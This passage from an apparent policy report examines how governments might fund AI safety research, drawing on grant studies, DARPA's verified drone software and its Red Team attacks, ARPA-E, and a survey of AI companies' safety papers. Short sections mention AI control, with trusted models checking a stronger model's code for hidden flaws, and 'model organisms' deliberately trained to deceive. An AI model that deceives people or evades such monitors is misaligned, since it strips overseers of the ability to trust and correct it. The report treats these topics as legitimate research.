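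The result for papers seems to contradict Azoulay and colleagues. Arora and colleagues found some response to papers in the life sciences, but they warn against generalising from that field to others. It is unclear whether AI resembles the life sciences in this respect, and the data end seven years before ChatGPT was released. Leading AI companies still do a good deal of basic research, which most large American firms have given up, and this should make them better able to use other people's research.

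Companies at the technological frontier gained more from trained people than their followers did, and responded less to university inventions. A funder trying to influence frontier AI companies therefore has more reason to pay for doctoral places and fellowships than for university prototypes. However, training is slow, and companies decide what their recruits work on, so a graduate with a publicly funded doctorate in interpretability could spend a career making products faster.

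Governments also have a reason to fund papers even if companies seem to ignore them. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that companies do more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when rivals' inventions do. A university avoids this spillover problem because it can publish a safety method without helping a competitor.

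Economy-wide patent data also favour universities. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sorts US patents filed between 1950 and 2015 by who paid for the research and who owned the result. Patents with public funding and private owners, many of them universities, were about 2 per cent of the total but accounted for roughly 20 per cent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and national income. Universities and research institutes had the strongest results per patent. Start-ups outperformed established companies only when publicly funded.

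Gazzani and colleagues also found that company research spending rose after these patents, whereas Arora and colleagues found that university patents reduced it. New firms may have gained while established ones cut back. Gazzani and colleagues relied on correlations, with controls for the business cycle and other influences. They had no near-random variation like the NIH windfalls, so their 20 per cent estimate is weaker evidence of cause and effect than any of the grant studies.

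### Patents and venture capital as measures of safety work

Nearly all of these results are based on patents, venture capital or sales. Patents are a sensible measure for drugs, because companies profit from drug research mainly through patents. But even for drugs, a patent may cite a paper that had no real influence on it, and companies may use research they never cite, as Ouellette (2018) pointed out in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*

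Patent counts can make a cut in university research funding look like a success. Howell and four co-authors followed researchers at 22 American universities after cuts in federal funding. A cut nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-technology start-up and reduced publications, especially the more basic and more cited ones, but it doubled the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent. According to NBER, the likely reason is that companies replaced some of the lost money under contracts that gave them rights to the results.

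This problem would be worse in AI safety. A safety method does the most good when every developer adopts it, but a patent lets its owner stop others from using it. Much assurance work also produces evidence rather than inventions. If testers find that a model can help with a cyberattack, the value of that finding depends on what the developer or a regulator does next. A careful experiment showing that a popular safeguard fails could be more valuable than a dozen patents, but it would not attract investors.

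Venture capital is a flawed measure of a grant's success for a different reason. It shows that investors expect a firm to make money, and a firm can make money from safety research by using it to build a more capable product. The grant studies would not reveal this shift away from safety. Howell could not link a firm's patents to the research the grant paid for, and an Air Force winner's later contract could be for a different technology. This limitation matters far more to a government that wants safer AI than to one that wants successful small firms.

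American agencies already judge similar grants by different results. Cohen et al. (2026) list venture capital, growth and acquisitions as outcomes for the National Science Foundation's small-business awards, but put more weight on deployment and wider spillovers at the Department of Energy. Spillovers can be large. Arora and colleagues describe a study by Myers and Lanahan that found three further patents at other firms for every patent by a recipient of the department's grants, so counting only recipients' patents would miss three-quarters of the total.

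Arora and colleagues found benefits from trained people in companies' papers and scientific staff as well as in their patents, so that result should carry over to AI safety better than most. The results from the Air Force's later contracts are also fairly close to what a safety funder wants to know, which is whether anyone adopted the work. The doubling of venture capital in energy carries over least well, except to safety tools with paying customers.

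A safety funder could run the same kind of comparison with better measures. It would keep the scores of all applicants, including those it rejected, and check some years later whether a developer had adopted each group's method, whether outside testers had used it, and whether the researchers still worked on safety. To detect a rise in adoption from 10 to 20 per cent with reasonable confidence, a funder needs about 200 winners and 200 comparable rejected applicants. A programme with 60 grants would have to pool its records with other funders, and they would all have to define adoption in the same way before the first results came in.

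## DARPA's verified drone software

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded speculative research for the US military since 1958, puts one person in charge of each programme. This programme manager, hired for three to five years, usually from a university or company, sets a technical goal, chooses the teams and can drop those that fall behind. Most grant competitions instead rank applicants by score, pay the winners and then largely leave them alone.

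DARPA runs no laboratories. Its managers contract research out to companies, universities and institutes, typically in phases, and a team that misses its target in one phase may get no money for the next. The armed forces are the intended customer, so a successful project has a possible buyer from the start.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that this model depends on flexible administration and on programme directors having real authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They think it suits research with a practical mission on an early-stage technology, in a field where good ideas do not easily get used. By "early-stage" they mean the bottom of the S-curve that technologies tend to follow, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near their limits. At this stage nobody knows whether the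 technology will take off, and a fairly small budget can help to find out.

An agency like DARPA has less to add where companies already pick up promising ideas, as they do with much alignment research, and its approach is better suited to assurance.

### Vehicles open to remote attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to build vehicle software that hackers could not take over remotely. The main published account is *The HACMS program* (2017) by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed the programme.

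A modern car contains between 30 and 100 small computers, which control the brakes, steering and much else over shared networks. In 2010 the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that someone who plugged into the diagnostic port under the steering wheel could replace the software on all of them. A year later they did the same in four ways without touching the car. In one, they made a digital song that played normally on a computer but took over the car when its CD player read the file. In another, they phoned the car's built-in mobile connection, 128 times on average, until they got past its security check. In 2015 two other researchers disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

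Military vehicles were no safer. HACMS began by giving professional attackers, called the Red Team, six weeks with its test vehicles and all their source code and design documents. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The programme also used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) reports that the Red Team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

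### What it means to prove software correct

Testers run a program on some inputs and check the results. Even a program that only picks the larger of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, so testers can try only a tiny sample. A proof covers every pair. Someone first writes a specification, which states in mathematical language what the program must do, and then builds a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets it. A separate program checks each step, so a reader has to trust the checker and the assumptions, but not the person who wrote the proof.

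HACMS relied on seL4, a microkernel designed by researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system. It has full control of the computer, so a bug there can undo every other protection. A proof shows that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code can do only what its specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows, for instance, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The booby-trapped song exploited a bug of that kind.

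The kernel's main use is to isolate programs from each other. A program running on seL4 can access memory, a device or another program only if it holds a "capability", which is a reference to that object and a list of permitted actions. The seL4 team proved that no program can gain more authority than the system's policy allows, or read or change another program's data without permission. Engineers can therefore run software they do not trust on the same computer as the software that flies the aircraft.

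This protection cost little speed. A standard message between programs took 227 processor cycles, against 206 on a comparable kernel without a proof.

### Three rounds of attack

HACMS ran in three phases of 18 months, and the Red Team attacked the vehicles again at the end of each. In the first phase, researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines in all, but did not yet use seL4. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that any valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller, so the security checks would not block legitimate commands. The Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, and this time could not break in.

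The second test was harder. Few engineers can replace all the software on a real aircraft, so the researchers added an unproved camera program running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, and used seL4 to isolate it. They then gave the Red Team full administrator control of the Linux side. During one flight, the attackers destroyed the camera program, but in six weeks they never got out of the isolated section or disturbed the flight controls. The Little Bird passed its own flight test with the new software 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

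By the third phase, DARPA was confident enough to allow a cyberattack with a safety pilot on board. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the pilot never touched the controls.

Boeing's engineers, not verification researchers, did most of the work on the helicopter. They first ran the old mission software unchanged in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. Then they split the software into separate compartments and rewrote the most sensitive parts, such as communications and cryptography, in a safer programming language. They left the camera and Wi-Fi software as it was, but isolated it from the rest of the system.

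The Red Team had broken into every original vehicle with the same time and access, so its six weeks of failed attacks provide a fair comparison, and a much more informative one than a developer's own tests. They do not rule out a successful attack in the future.

### What the proofs left out

A proof holds only if its assumptions are true. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not physically reach the vehicle. It also left out radio jamming, which can cut a drone off from its operator without any software fault. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets from how long operations take.

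Klein and colleagues, who built much of the system, acknowledge further gaps. Most of the software on the vehicles had no proof of full correctness. The proof for the program that sets up the compartments at start-up covered a detailed model of the program, but not its actual code. The argument that all the parts together made a secure aircraft remained informal.

Verified software can still contain bugs in the parts its proof doesn't cover. Fisher and colleagues report that the computer scientist John Regehr used random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. He found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The CompCert bugs were in parts that the proof assumed were correct. In the proved parts, he found none of the errors that he found in every other compiler, despite using about six years of computer time.

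The same kind of isolation could contain an AI system that its developer does not fully trust, but it would prevent only some harm. Once attackers controlled the Little Bird's camera software, they could do no worse than send false data through its one permitted channel, and the mission software checked that data. An AI model also sends its advice and code through a permitted channel, and bad advice can be much harder to recognise than a bad camera reading.

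### The cost of a proof

The seL4 team estimated that it spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct and nine more on the tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of code. A blog post from the team, microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), put the total cost at under $400 per line of code, excluding one-off spending on tools.

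That comes to less than $4 million for the kernel, a trivial sum for a large company. At the same rate, the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have cost up to $32 million. For most of the code, the HACMS teams settled for weaker guarantees, such as freedom from memory errors, which a specially designed programming language could provide for much less money.

AI is now reducing the labour. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model small enough for a team to run on its own machines, and it proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27 per cent, on a different selection of 340 theorems. The model had learned from other seL4 proofs and was given definitions and intermediate results that human experts had already worked out, so it did less than half of the original work. But it has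 only 7 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable.

When proofs become cheaper, the specification is the harder part. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the seL4 kernel took more effort than the CompCert compiler partly because correctness is easy to define for a compiler but takes a long document to define for a kernel. Nobody has a definition of an honest or harmless chatbot that a machine could check. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which relies on formal verification, also faces this difficulty. As proofs get cheaper, a public funder has less reason to pay people to write them and more reason to pay for specifications that everyone can use.

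### Why no company had paid for it

If money was not the obstacle, something else must have kept companies from doing this work. Fisher and colleagues point first to a shortage of skills, citing a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Writing proofs also delays a product, so a rival that skips them gets to market sooner. The law has rarely made software companies pay for the damage their bugs cause, so they have little reason to spend heavily on preventing it.

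Companies did pay for cheaper kinds of verification. Facebook built a tool called Infer that checks each change to its apps in less than ten minutes, though it rules out only a few kinds of bug. Amazon's engineers used another method to find rare design errors in its cloud services. Both improved their companies' products almost at once. If DARPA had paid for tools like these, its money would probably have replaced private spending.

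The stronger proofs look much more like additional research. The seL4 team published its main proof in 2009, yet four years later the Red Team could still take over the Little Bird. Four years is a short time in aviation, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the reasons Fisher and colleagues give. Paying for such proofs would also draw few people away from AI safety, because most verification specialists work in other fields.

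DARPA deserves only some of the credit for this result, because other governments had already paid for the riskiest part of the work. It funded HACMS largely because seL4 and CompCert already existed, and CompCert came from Inria, a French public research institute. An agency that copied only the DARPA stage, with its deadlines and demonstrations, would need someone else to keep funding the slower research that comes first.

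### Who used it afterwards

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, that contractors would learn to supply them, and that the same firms would then make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. The military part has gone furthest. By 2020, when CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* announced an independent body to look after the kernel, seL4's uses included defence systems and autonomous air and ground vehicles. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, worked with Australia's defence scientists on a device that lets one screen safely show information from several classified networks.

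Abstracts for the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference for the kernel's users and developers, describe ten years of work with seL4 at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, satellite software from a US Air Force laboratory, and a version of the kernel for a small robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. DARPA also still funds such work. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes a project with the aerospace company Collins and others, under a DARPA programme that aims to build proof tools into ordinary software development.

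Most of these users are governments or their contractors. One panel at the 2026 summit discussed a deadlock in which nobody invests in maturing the technology without a market, no market develops until regulators require it, and regulators will not require an immature technology. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2018 that engineers could already build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. If that were true for most products, more companies would probably have switched by now. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, still discusses practical challenges to using it.

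Regulation may do more than another demonstration to get verified software adopted. June Andronick, who worked on the original proof, reported at the summit that a draft European standard for operating systems now accepts formal verification as a way to meet security requirements. Earlier drafts did not mention it, so the maker of a proved system would also have had to produce weaker evidence. The standard was not yet final, and the law behind it, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies in full only from December 2027. A funder of AI assurance can expect a similar wait for adoption unless a regulator or a large buyer is ready to ask for the results.

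### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The DARPA model had worked much less well in the 1980s. In 1983 DARPA began trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think, and it spent just over $1 billion over the next ten years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives a detailed history. DARPA planned to develop faster chips, new computer designs and AI software together, then combine them in a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy (*Computer technology*, Issues in Science and Technology).

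DARPA's plan never produced the machine intelligence it called for. DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, worked for particular jobs but never became the general reasoning software the plan needed. Computer vision also fell far short of what the plan required.

Other parts did well: speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the Navy got useful planning tools. Some people credited a logistics program called DART with saving enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all of the initiative's spending on AI, though Roland and Shiman report this only as hearsay.

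Roland and Shiman argue that managers can coordinate the parts of a large system when those parts exist or are within reach, as with the Apollo spacecraft, but not when researchers still have to invent them. HACMS began with a working kernel and compiler, whereas Strategic Computing needed several breakthroughs to arrive on time and fit together. A programme that promised a complete solution to alignment by a fixed date would have the same weakness as Strategic Computing.

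The directors' short terms did not help either. DARPA had seven directors during the decade, one of them acting, and its managers tried at least eight ways to run the initiative. Its first two leaders, Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper, never agreed on whether to follow promising research wherever it led or work back from the military products.

DARPA also affected the computer industry by buying machines from Thinking Machines, a young company whose computers used thousands of processors at once, and placing them with researchers. In 1993 congressional auditors found that DARPA had neglected other suppliers, and a year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy. Some observers thought DARPA's support had shielded the company from the market for too long. A safety agency that became the main customer of a few testing firms could also shield them for too long.

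How successful Strategic Computing looks also depends on when it is judged. The initiative helped to fund Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab vehicles, which were still used for research when Roland and Shiman finished their book. In the 2000s DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a series of prize races, which led to the first self-driving cars. Some of the initiative's money may therefore have paid off much later.

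### Judging an agency by its successes

DARPA's directors like to remind Congress of successes such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but according to Roland and Shiman, they never mention the Strategic Computing programme. DARPA commissioned the two historians to write about the programme, but later withdrew its support. The official responsible reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. The historians found no sign of a cover-up, but never got full access to the records.

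By one loose guess, perhaps 85 per cent of DARPA's attempts fail. Even a rough failure rate is useful, because the cost of each success should include a share of the money spent on failures. If an agency runs 100 programmes at $50 million each and 15 succeed, it spends about $333 million per success. The agency may still be excellent value if an average success is worth more than that, but a list of its successes is not enough to show whether it is.

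HACMS is one of DARPA's successes, and the main accounts of it come from the people who managed it and the people who built seL4. DARPA also hired the Red Team, but the team's results are still good evidence that the software resisted attack. They don't show how often programmes like this work. Howell's method for studying energy grants is little help here, because DARPA's managers choose projects at their own discretion and leave no ranked list of applicants who narrowly lost.

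Roland and Shiman want Congress to require a post-mortem whenever it pays for a project on the scale of Strategic Computing. An agency for AI safety could arrange one before its first programme starts, and pay the reviewers in advance so that a later director could not withdraw their funding.

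## ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA

The US Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in 2007 as a DARPA for energy, and it opened in 2009 with money from that year's economic stimulus. Its programme directors usually stay for three years and have much the same powers as DARPA's managers. The scientists who proposed the agency wanted its budget to reach $1 billion a year, but it received $306 million in 2017.

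ARPA-E is the best-measured copy of DARPA because it has outside experts score every full proposal and keeps rejected applicants' scores. Unlike DARPA's contractors, its awardees can't rely on the armed forces to buy their results and have to find customers in ordinary markets. This makes their experience more relevant to AI safety.

The agency looks for "white space", meaning research that neither companies nor other public programmes will pay for. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review ordered by Congress, applicants must explain why other funders will not support the project, and one director took "blank stares" from other energy officials as a sign that an idea was worth pursuing. Applicants have an interest in claiming that nobody else would pay, and not everyone believed them. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget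 by 93 per cent, arguing that the private sector was better placed to do such work, Inside Climate News reported.

### Start-ups with and without an award

ARPA-E seems to have funded neglected areas. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed the 25 start-ups that won awards from the agency in 2010. Nine worked on energy storage, which accounted for only 6 per cent of American clean-technology start-ups, and one worked on solar panels, which accounted for a fifth.

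The full dataset covers 1,287 firms founded between 2005 and 2010. Besides the winners, it includes start-ups that ARPA-E had rejected, start-ups with grants from the Energy Department's much larger Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), and firms with no connection to either. Goldstein and colleagues controlled for each firm's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. They then repeated the analysis on 238 closely matched firms, including 23 of the winners.

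From 2011 to 2014, ARPA-E winners filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms. In the matched sample, the 95 per cent range was 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants and firms with EERE grants did not patent more than other start-ups, so neither applying to ARPA-E nor receiving public money seems to explain the difference.

The directors may have picked more inventive firms. Before 2010, 56 per cent of the winners had filed a patent and 56 per cent had raised venture capital, against 38 and 18 per cent of the rejected firms. The statistical controls account for those differences, but not for anything the directors noticed in a proposal that isn't in the data. ARPA-E also celebrates patents as an achievement, so its staff may have encouraged firms to file more of them.

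Goldstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the winners and similar firms in venture capital raised by 2017, survival to 2019, or the chance of a sale or stock-market listing. But with only 25 winners, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The effect on venture capital could be anything from a 30 per cent reduction to a fivefold increase. That range includes a gain as large as the one Howell found for the department's much smaller early grants.

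The rejected firms raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar firms that had not applied. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that ARPA-E may attract riskier ventures, and that an award may help the winners catch up. Another possible explanation is that the study under-represented rejected firms that already had investors. It could identify only applicants that had agreed to let ARPA-E advertise their ideas on its website, which accounted for 18 per cent of its 565 rejections, and firms with investors had less reason to agree.

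These results are a reason for caution about the figures that agencies publish. In 2016 ARPA-E announced that 45 of its projects had raised more than $1.25 billion from private investors. That total may overstate how much private money the awards crowded in, because many of the firms were already attractive to investors, and similar firms without awards also raised money. The study may also have missed some of the agency's success, because it followed only start-ups that held awards themselves. The National Academies counted 20 companies that formed after ARPA-E funding, all of them from universities.

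### Choosing against the reviewers

ARPA-E's directors do not have to follow the reviewers' scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines how the directors used this freedom on 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. The proposals had an average of three reviews each, with scores from 1 to 5, and the directors selected 31 per cent of them.

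For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won on scores alone. If a director had chosen nine, for example, these were the nine with the highest average scores. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent would not have won on scores alone. If the directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been nearer 69 per cent, so they did give the scores some weight.

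They also favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. An extra point on a proposal's highest score raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on its lowest score made no clear difference, so one enthusiastic reviewer could outweigh a hostile one. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" did better than others with the same average score, but Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so this result could be partly due to chance.

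The low-scoring projects produced papers, patent applications and commercial progress about as often as the others, but this finding is imprecise. For patent applications, the true difference could be anything from about 20 percentage points worse to 25 points better. However, projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

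The study suggests that the directors' discretion did little visible harm in the short term. It does not show that discretion worked better than selecting by score, because nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. The National Academies went further and said there was "strong and consistent" evidence that the chosen projects had at least as much potential as projects selected by score would have had. But Goldstein and Kearney did the Academies' analysis of selection as consultants, so it is not independent support. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

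Giving directors discretion over funding is attractive in AI safety because an unusual idea may have only one expert supporter, but it also carries a greater risk of conflicts of interest there. ARPA-E brings in another director when the usual one has a conflict. This is manageable in energy because the field is large, but AI safety is so small that many directors would have worked for an applicant or hope to work for one later.

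### Changing and ending projects

ARPA-E's directors review each project every quarter and rate it green, yellow or red. A project rated red had a 66 per cent chance of being red again the next quarter and only a 5 per cent chance of turning green. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or removed. When a team misses a target, the director tries to find out why, and may change the target if the team has learned that it was the wrong one.

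In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that ARPA-E staff changed project timelines more than anything else, and reacted more to poor results than to good ones. Projects that lost time or money produced less than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This may be because staff correctly identified the weak projects, but a team that loses funding halfway through would probably produce less anyway.

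Although ARPA-E promises to stop failing projects, it rarely cancelled one outright. The National Academies counted 25 projects that ended early, but they give the total number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the share was between 6 and 11 per cent. On average, directors extended projects by half a year and added $0.2 million to their budgets.

Directors' short terms did less damage at ARPA-E than the history of Strategic Computing might suggest. About 70 per cent of projects changed director at least once, and these were no more likely than the rest to end early or finish on a red rating. Regular reviews and written milestones may have helped new directors to take over. AI safety projects would need at least as much room to change course as ARPA-E's, because new models can make a three-year plan obsolete. ARIA, the British agency, has already used this kind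 of freedom to stop a funding round in its Safeguarded AI programme.

### Earlier and later copies

Other attempts to copy DARPA in the United States have gone worse, though the evidence comes from histories and testimony rather than comparisons with rejected applicants. The Energy Department ran a small division for high-risk research from 1977 to 2000. The division remained under the department's ordinary management and civil service rules, and its budget in the mid-1990s was only $10 million to $11 million a year. The National Academies concluded that it never produced the transformational results it was meant to produce.

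The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, created in 2002, had a legal mandate much like DARPA's. But officials above it controlled its budget and choice of projects, and for most of its existence it funded conventional research with moderate risk. Its 2007 budget was $38 million, against DARPA's $3.1 billion. Both cases suggest that independence matters more than the ARPA name, although either agency might have failed simply because it was small.

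Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urged the newest agencies modelled on DARPA to build in variation from the start so that they could later tell whether they had made a difference. A safety agency could do this cheaply by letting directors choose half of its projects and giving the rest to the proposals with the highest review scores. After a few years it would know how the reviewers' favourites perform when funded, which cannot be learned from ARPA-E's records.

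### Inventions without a buyer

The National Academies compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other Energy Department offices: the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE).

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards that led to a patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Awards that led to a paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
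| Spending per patent | $8.2m | $18.1m | $28.4m |

ARPA-E's awards were larger and longer than those of the Office of Science. Once the analysis adjusted for this, the two published at the same rate, but ARPA-E still led in patents. These results don't establish how the agency affected the energy system. The National Academies found no sign that it was failing, but judged six years too short to see widespread use of its technologies. They thought the available data made it impossible to compare costs and benefits, and advised ARPA-E to track its awardees for at least ten years after their funding ended.

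A new energy technology needs a lot of money to get from the laboratory to the market, a stretch investors call the "valley of death", and it often has to compete with cheap, established sources of the same electricity or fuel. University of Cambridge researchers who worked on the start-up study argued that ARPA-E's support does not get firms across the valley.

One ARPA-E programme paid 14 teams to develop semiconductors that waste less power than silicon. The National Academies approved of the projects but noticed that most large manufacturers were not involved. The programme lacked "catchers", companies that could make the product if the research succeeded. Silicon was cheap and had established suppliers, and a replacement might need ten years to earn a profit.

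ARPA-E employed 13 advisers to help its teams reach the market. Academics and young firms found them useful, but companies experienced in selling products mostly did not. Advice can help inventors find customers, though it cannot create demand for an invention. Governments can also pay for full-scale demonstrations. Hart (2017), in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, considers this necessary because private investors will not fully fund them, but warns that the federal government has a poor record of choosing and managing them.

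### Who would adopt a safety technique

Frontier companies are the most direct customers for a new safety technique. They can add a training method to their next model without building a factory, so adoption may be much quicker than in energy. But the technique could cost far more to use than to invent. Suppose a $2.4 million grant, about the average for a finished ARPA-E project, pays for a monitor that checks a model's work as it runs. If the monitor added 1 per cent to Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, it would cost the company almost $180 million a year at the early 2026 rate of spending. Managers might accept that for a monitor that customers wanted, but probably not for one that guarded only against a rare disaster. If the few frontier companies all declined, the inventor would have no other buyers.

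A regulator can create demand for a result by requiring it, as Europe's draft standard may do for verified operating systems. But the regulator first needs evidence that companies can achieve the result at a tolerable cost. A public funder that hopes regulators will require a result should therefore expect to pay for large trials as well as the original research, and to publish the failures.

Insurers would want a test that predicts which AI systems will lead to claims. For frequent, moderate losses, such as leaked customer data, they could check the test against their records. They would have no such records for a catastrophe, and the damage could be more than they can pay for. They would probably be least interested in the risks that most concern the public.

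A government that buys AI systems is the closest equivalent to DARPA's military customer, because it can write safety requirements into its contracts. Its influence depends on how much it buys. A $10 million contract is less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Several governments with the same requirements would have more influence, and so would a single government buying from a small supplier, as in much of the market for verified software.

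A safety funder could ask applicants to name an organisation that would use the result and have it describe the evidence it would need. This would have exposed the lack of manufacturers in the semiconductor programme. It could also steer public money towards work that companies would pay for themselves, since a company eager to have a technique may already be developing it. However, if nobody will fund a piece of research, that may be because nobody wants the result.

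The most promising projects are those a company would use if they worked but will not pay to attempt. Goldstein and colleagues cite a company that told government auditors it could not fund ARPA-E's kind of project because its management required a return of at least 20 per cent a year. One ARPA-E programme aimed for electric-car batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when they usually cost $800 to $1,200. Carmakers had an obvious use for such a battery, and the programme was among the agency's most productive in attracting further funding and forming companies. In AI safety, a reliable way to tell from a model's internal activity that it is lying might have similar appeal, since every frontier company could use one and nobody knows whether it is possible. A method that makes models safer but slower would need a regulator or a large buyer to ask for it.

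## What AI companies publish about safety and what they leave out

The papers that AI companies publish are a rough guide to the safety research they already pay for. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on technical ways to make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Companies keep some research private, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies would gain from researching each topic. They wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

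### Eighty papers in eleven topics

Delaney and colleagues looked through the three companies' websites. They also searched a public archive for research papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper under the topic it fit best.

| Topic | Papers | Share | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's preferences | 31 | 39% | More helpful and less offensive products |
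| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Better understanding of its models, easier hiring |
| Robustness: proper behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Products fit for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | Evidence for regulators and customers |
| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain money or influence | 3 | 4% | Little, and limits may make products less useful |
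| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Fewer false answers |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI whose safety is easier to prove | 2 | 3% | Very little in the near future |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Easier compliance with privacy law |
| Deliberately misaligned example models | 1 | 1% | Little, and results may invite regulation |
| Multi-agent safety: risks when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% | Agents that work together better |
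| Control: limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 0 | 0% | Freedom to use models it cannot fully trust |

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

The last column summarises three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation with customers and possible recruits, help it comply with or influence regulation, and make its products more useful.

Training on human feedback makes chatbots less likely to give offensive answers or advice that the law might forbid, and better at doing what people ask. But the same research topic also includes methods that may need years of work. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them, which might help people check work that is too difficult for them to assess alone. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods they could use soon, so even a topic with 31 papers can contain neglected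 research.

Public money may still add something to safety evaluations, even though the topic is already popular. Companies want tests that will satisfy regulators, but they also have a reason to make those tests easy to pass. An outside tester that depends on the companies for work has much the same incentive. A government that pays for a stricter test therefore isn't duplicating a company's work, even if both tests cover the same danger.

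Companies' incentives mostly discourage research on deliberately misaligned models, which researchers call "model organisms" after the mice that biologists study in place of humans. A researcher might train a small model to deceive people, then test whether a safety method removes the deception. The results do little to improve a product. They could also alarm the public, strengthen the case for regulation, and make a court more likely to find the company negligent because it knew about the fault.

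The analysis leaves out what a company's staff and managers personally care about. Delaney and colleagues thought it unclear how concern about catastrophe would affect which topics a company chooses, and suggested that profit might matter more as the financial stakes grew. The omission is significant for Anthropic, which wrote well over half of the interpretability papers even though few customers would notice the results. Delaney and colleagues concede that the company's values and history may be the reason.

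### Which gaps they expected to last

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting three topics: misaligned example models, multi-agent safety and safety by design. If several companies' systems interact and cause an accident, it may be unclear which company was responsible, so each company has little reputation at stake in multi-agent safety and regulators find it hard to write rules for it. Safety by design takes a long time and could mean abandoning the training methods that companies' products depend on.

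Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. In one version of control, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's code for hidden flaws. Control is a surprising choice, because they had found no company papers on it and only weak incentives for companies to pursue it, but they reasoned that companies would take it up if outsiders first showed that it was promising. Control would then resemble the cheap car batteries that ARPA-E funded, which carmakers could use if someone else paid for the early attempts.

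### What the count misses

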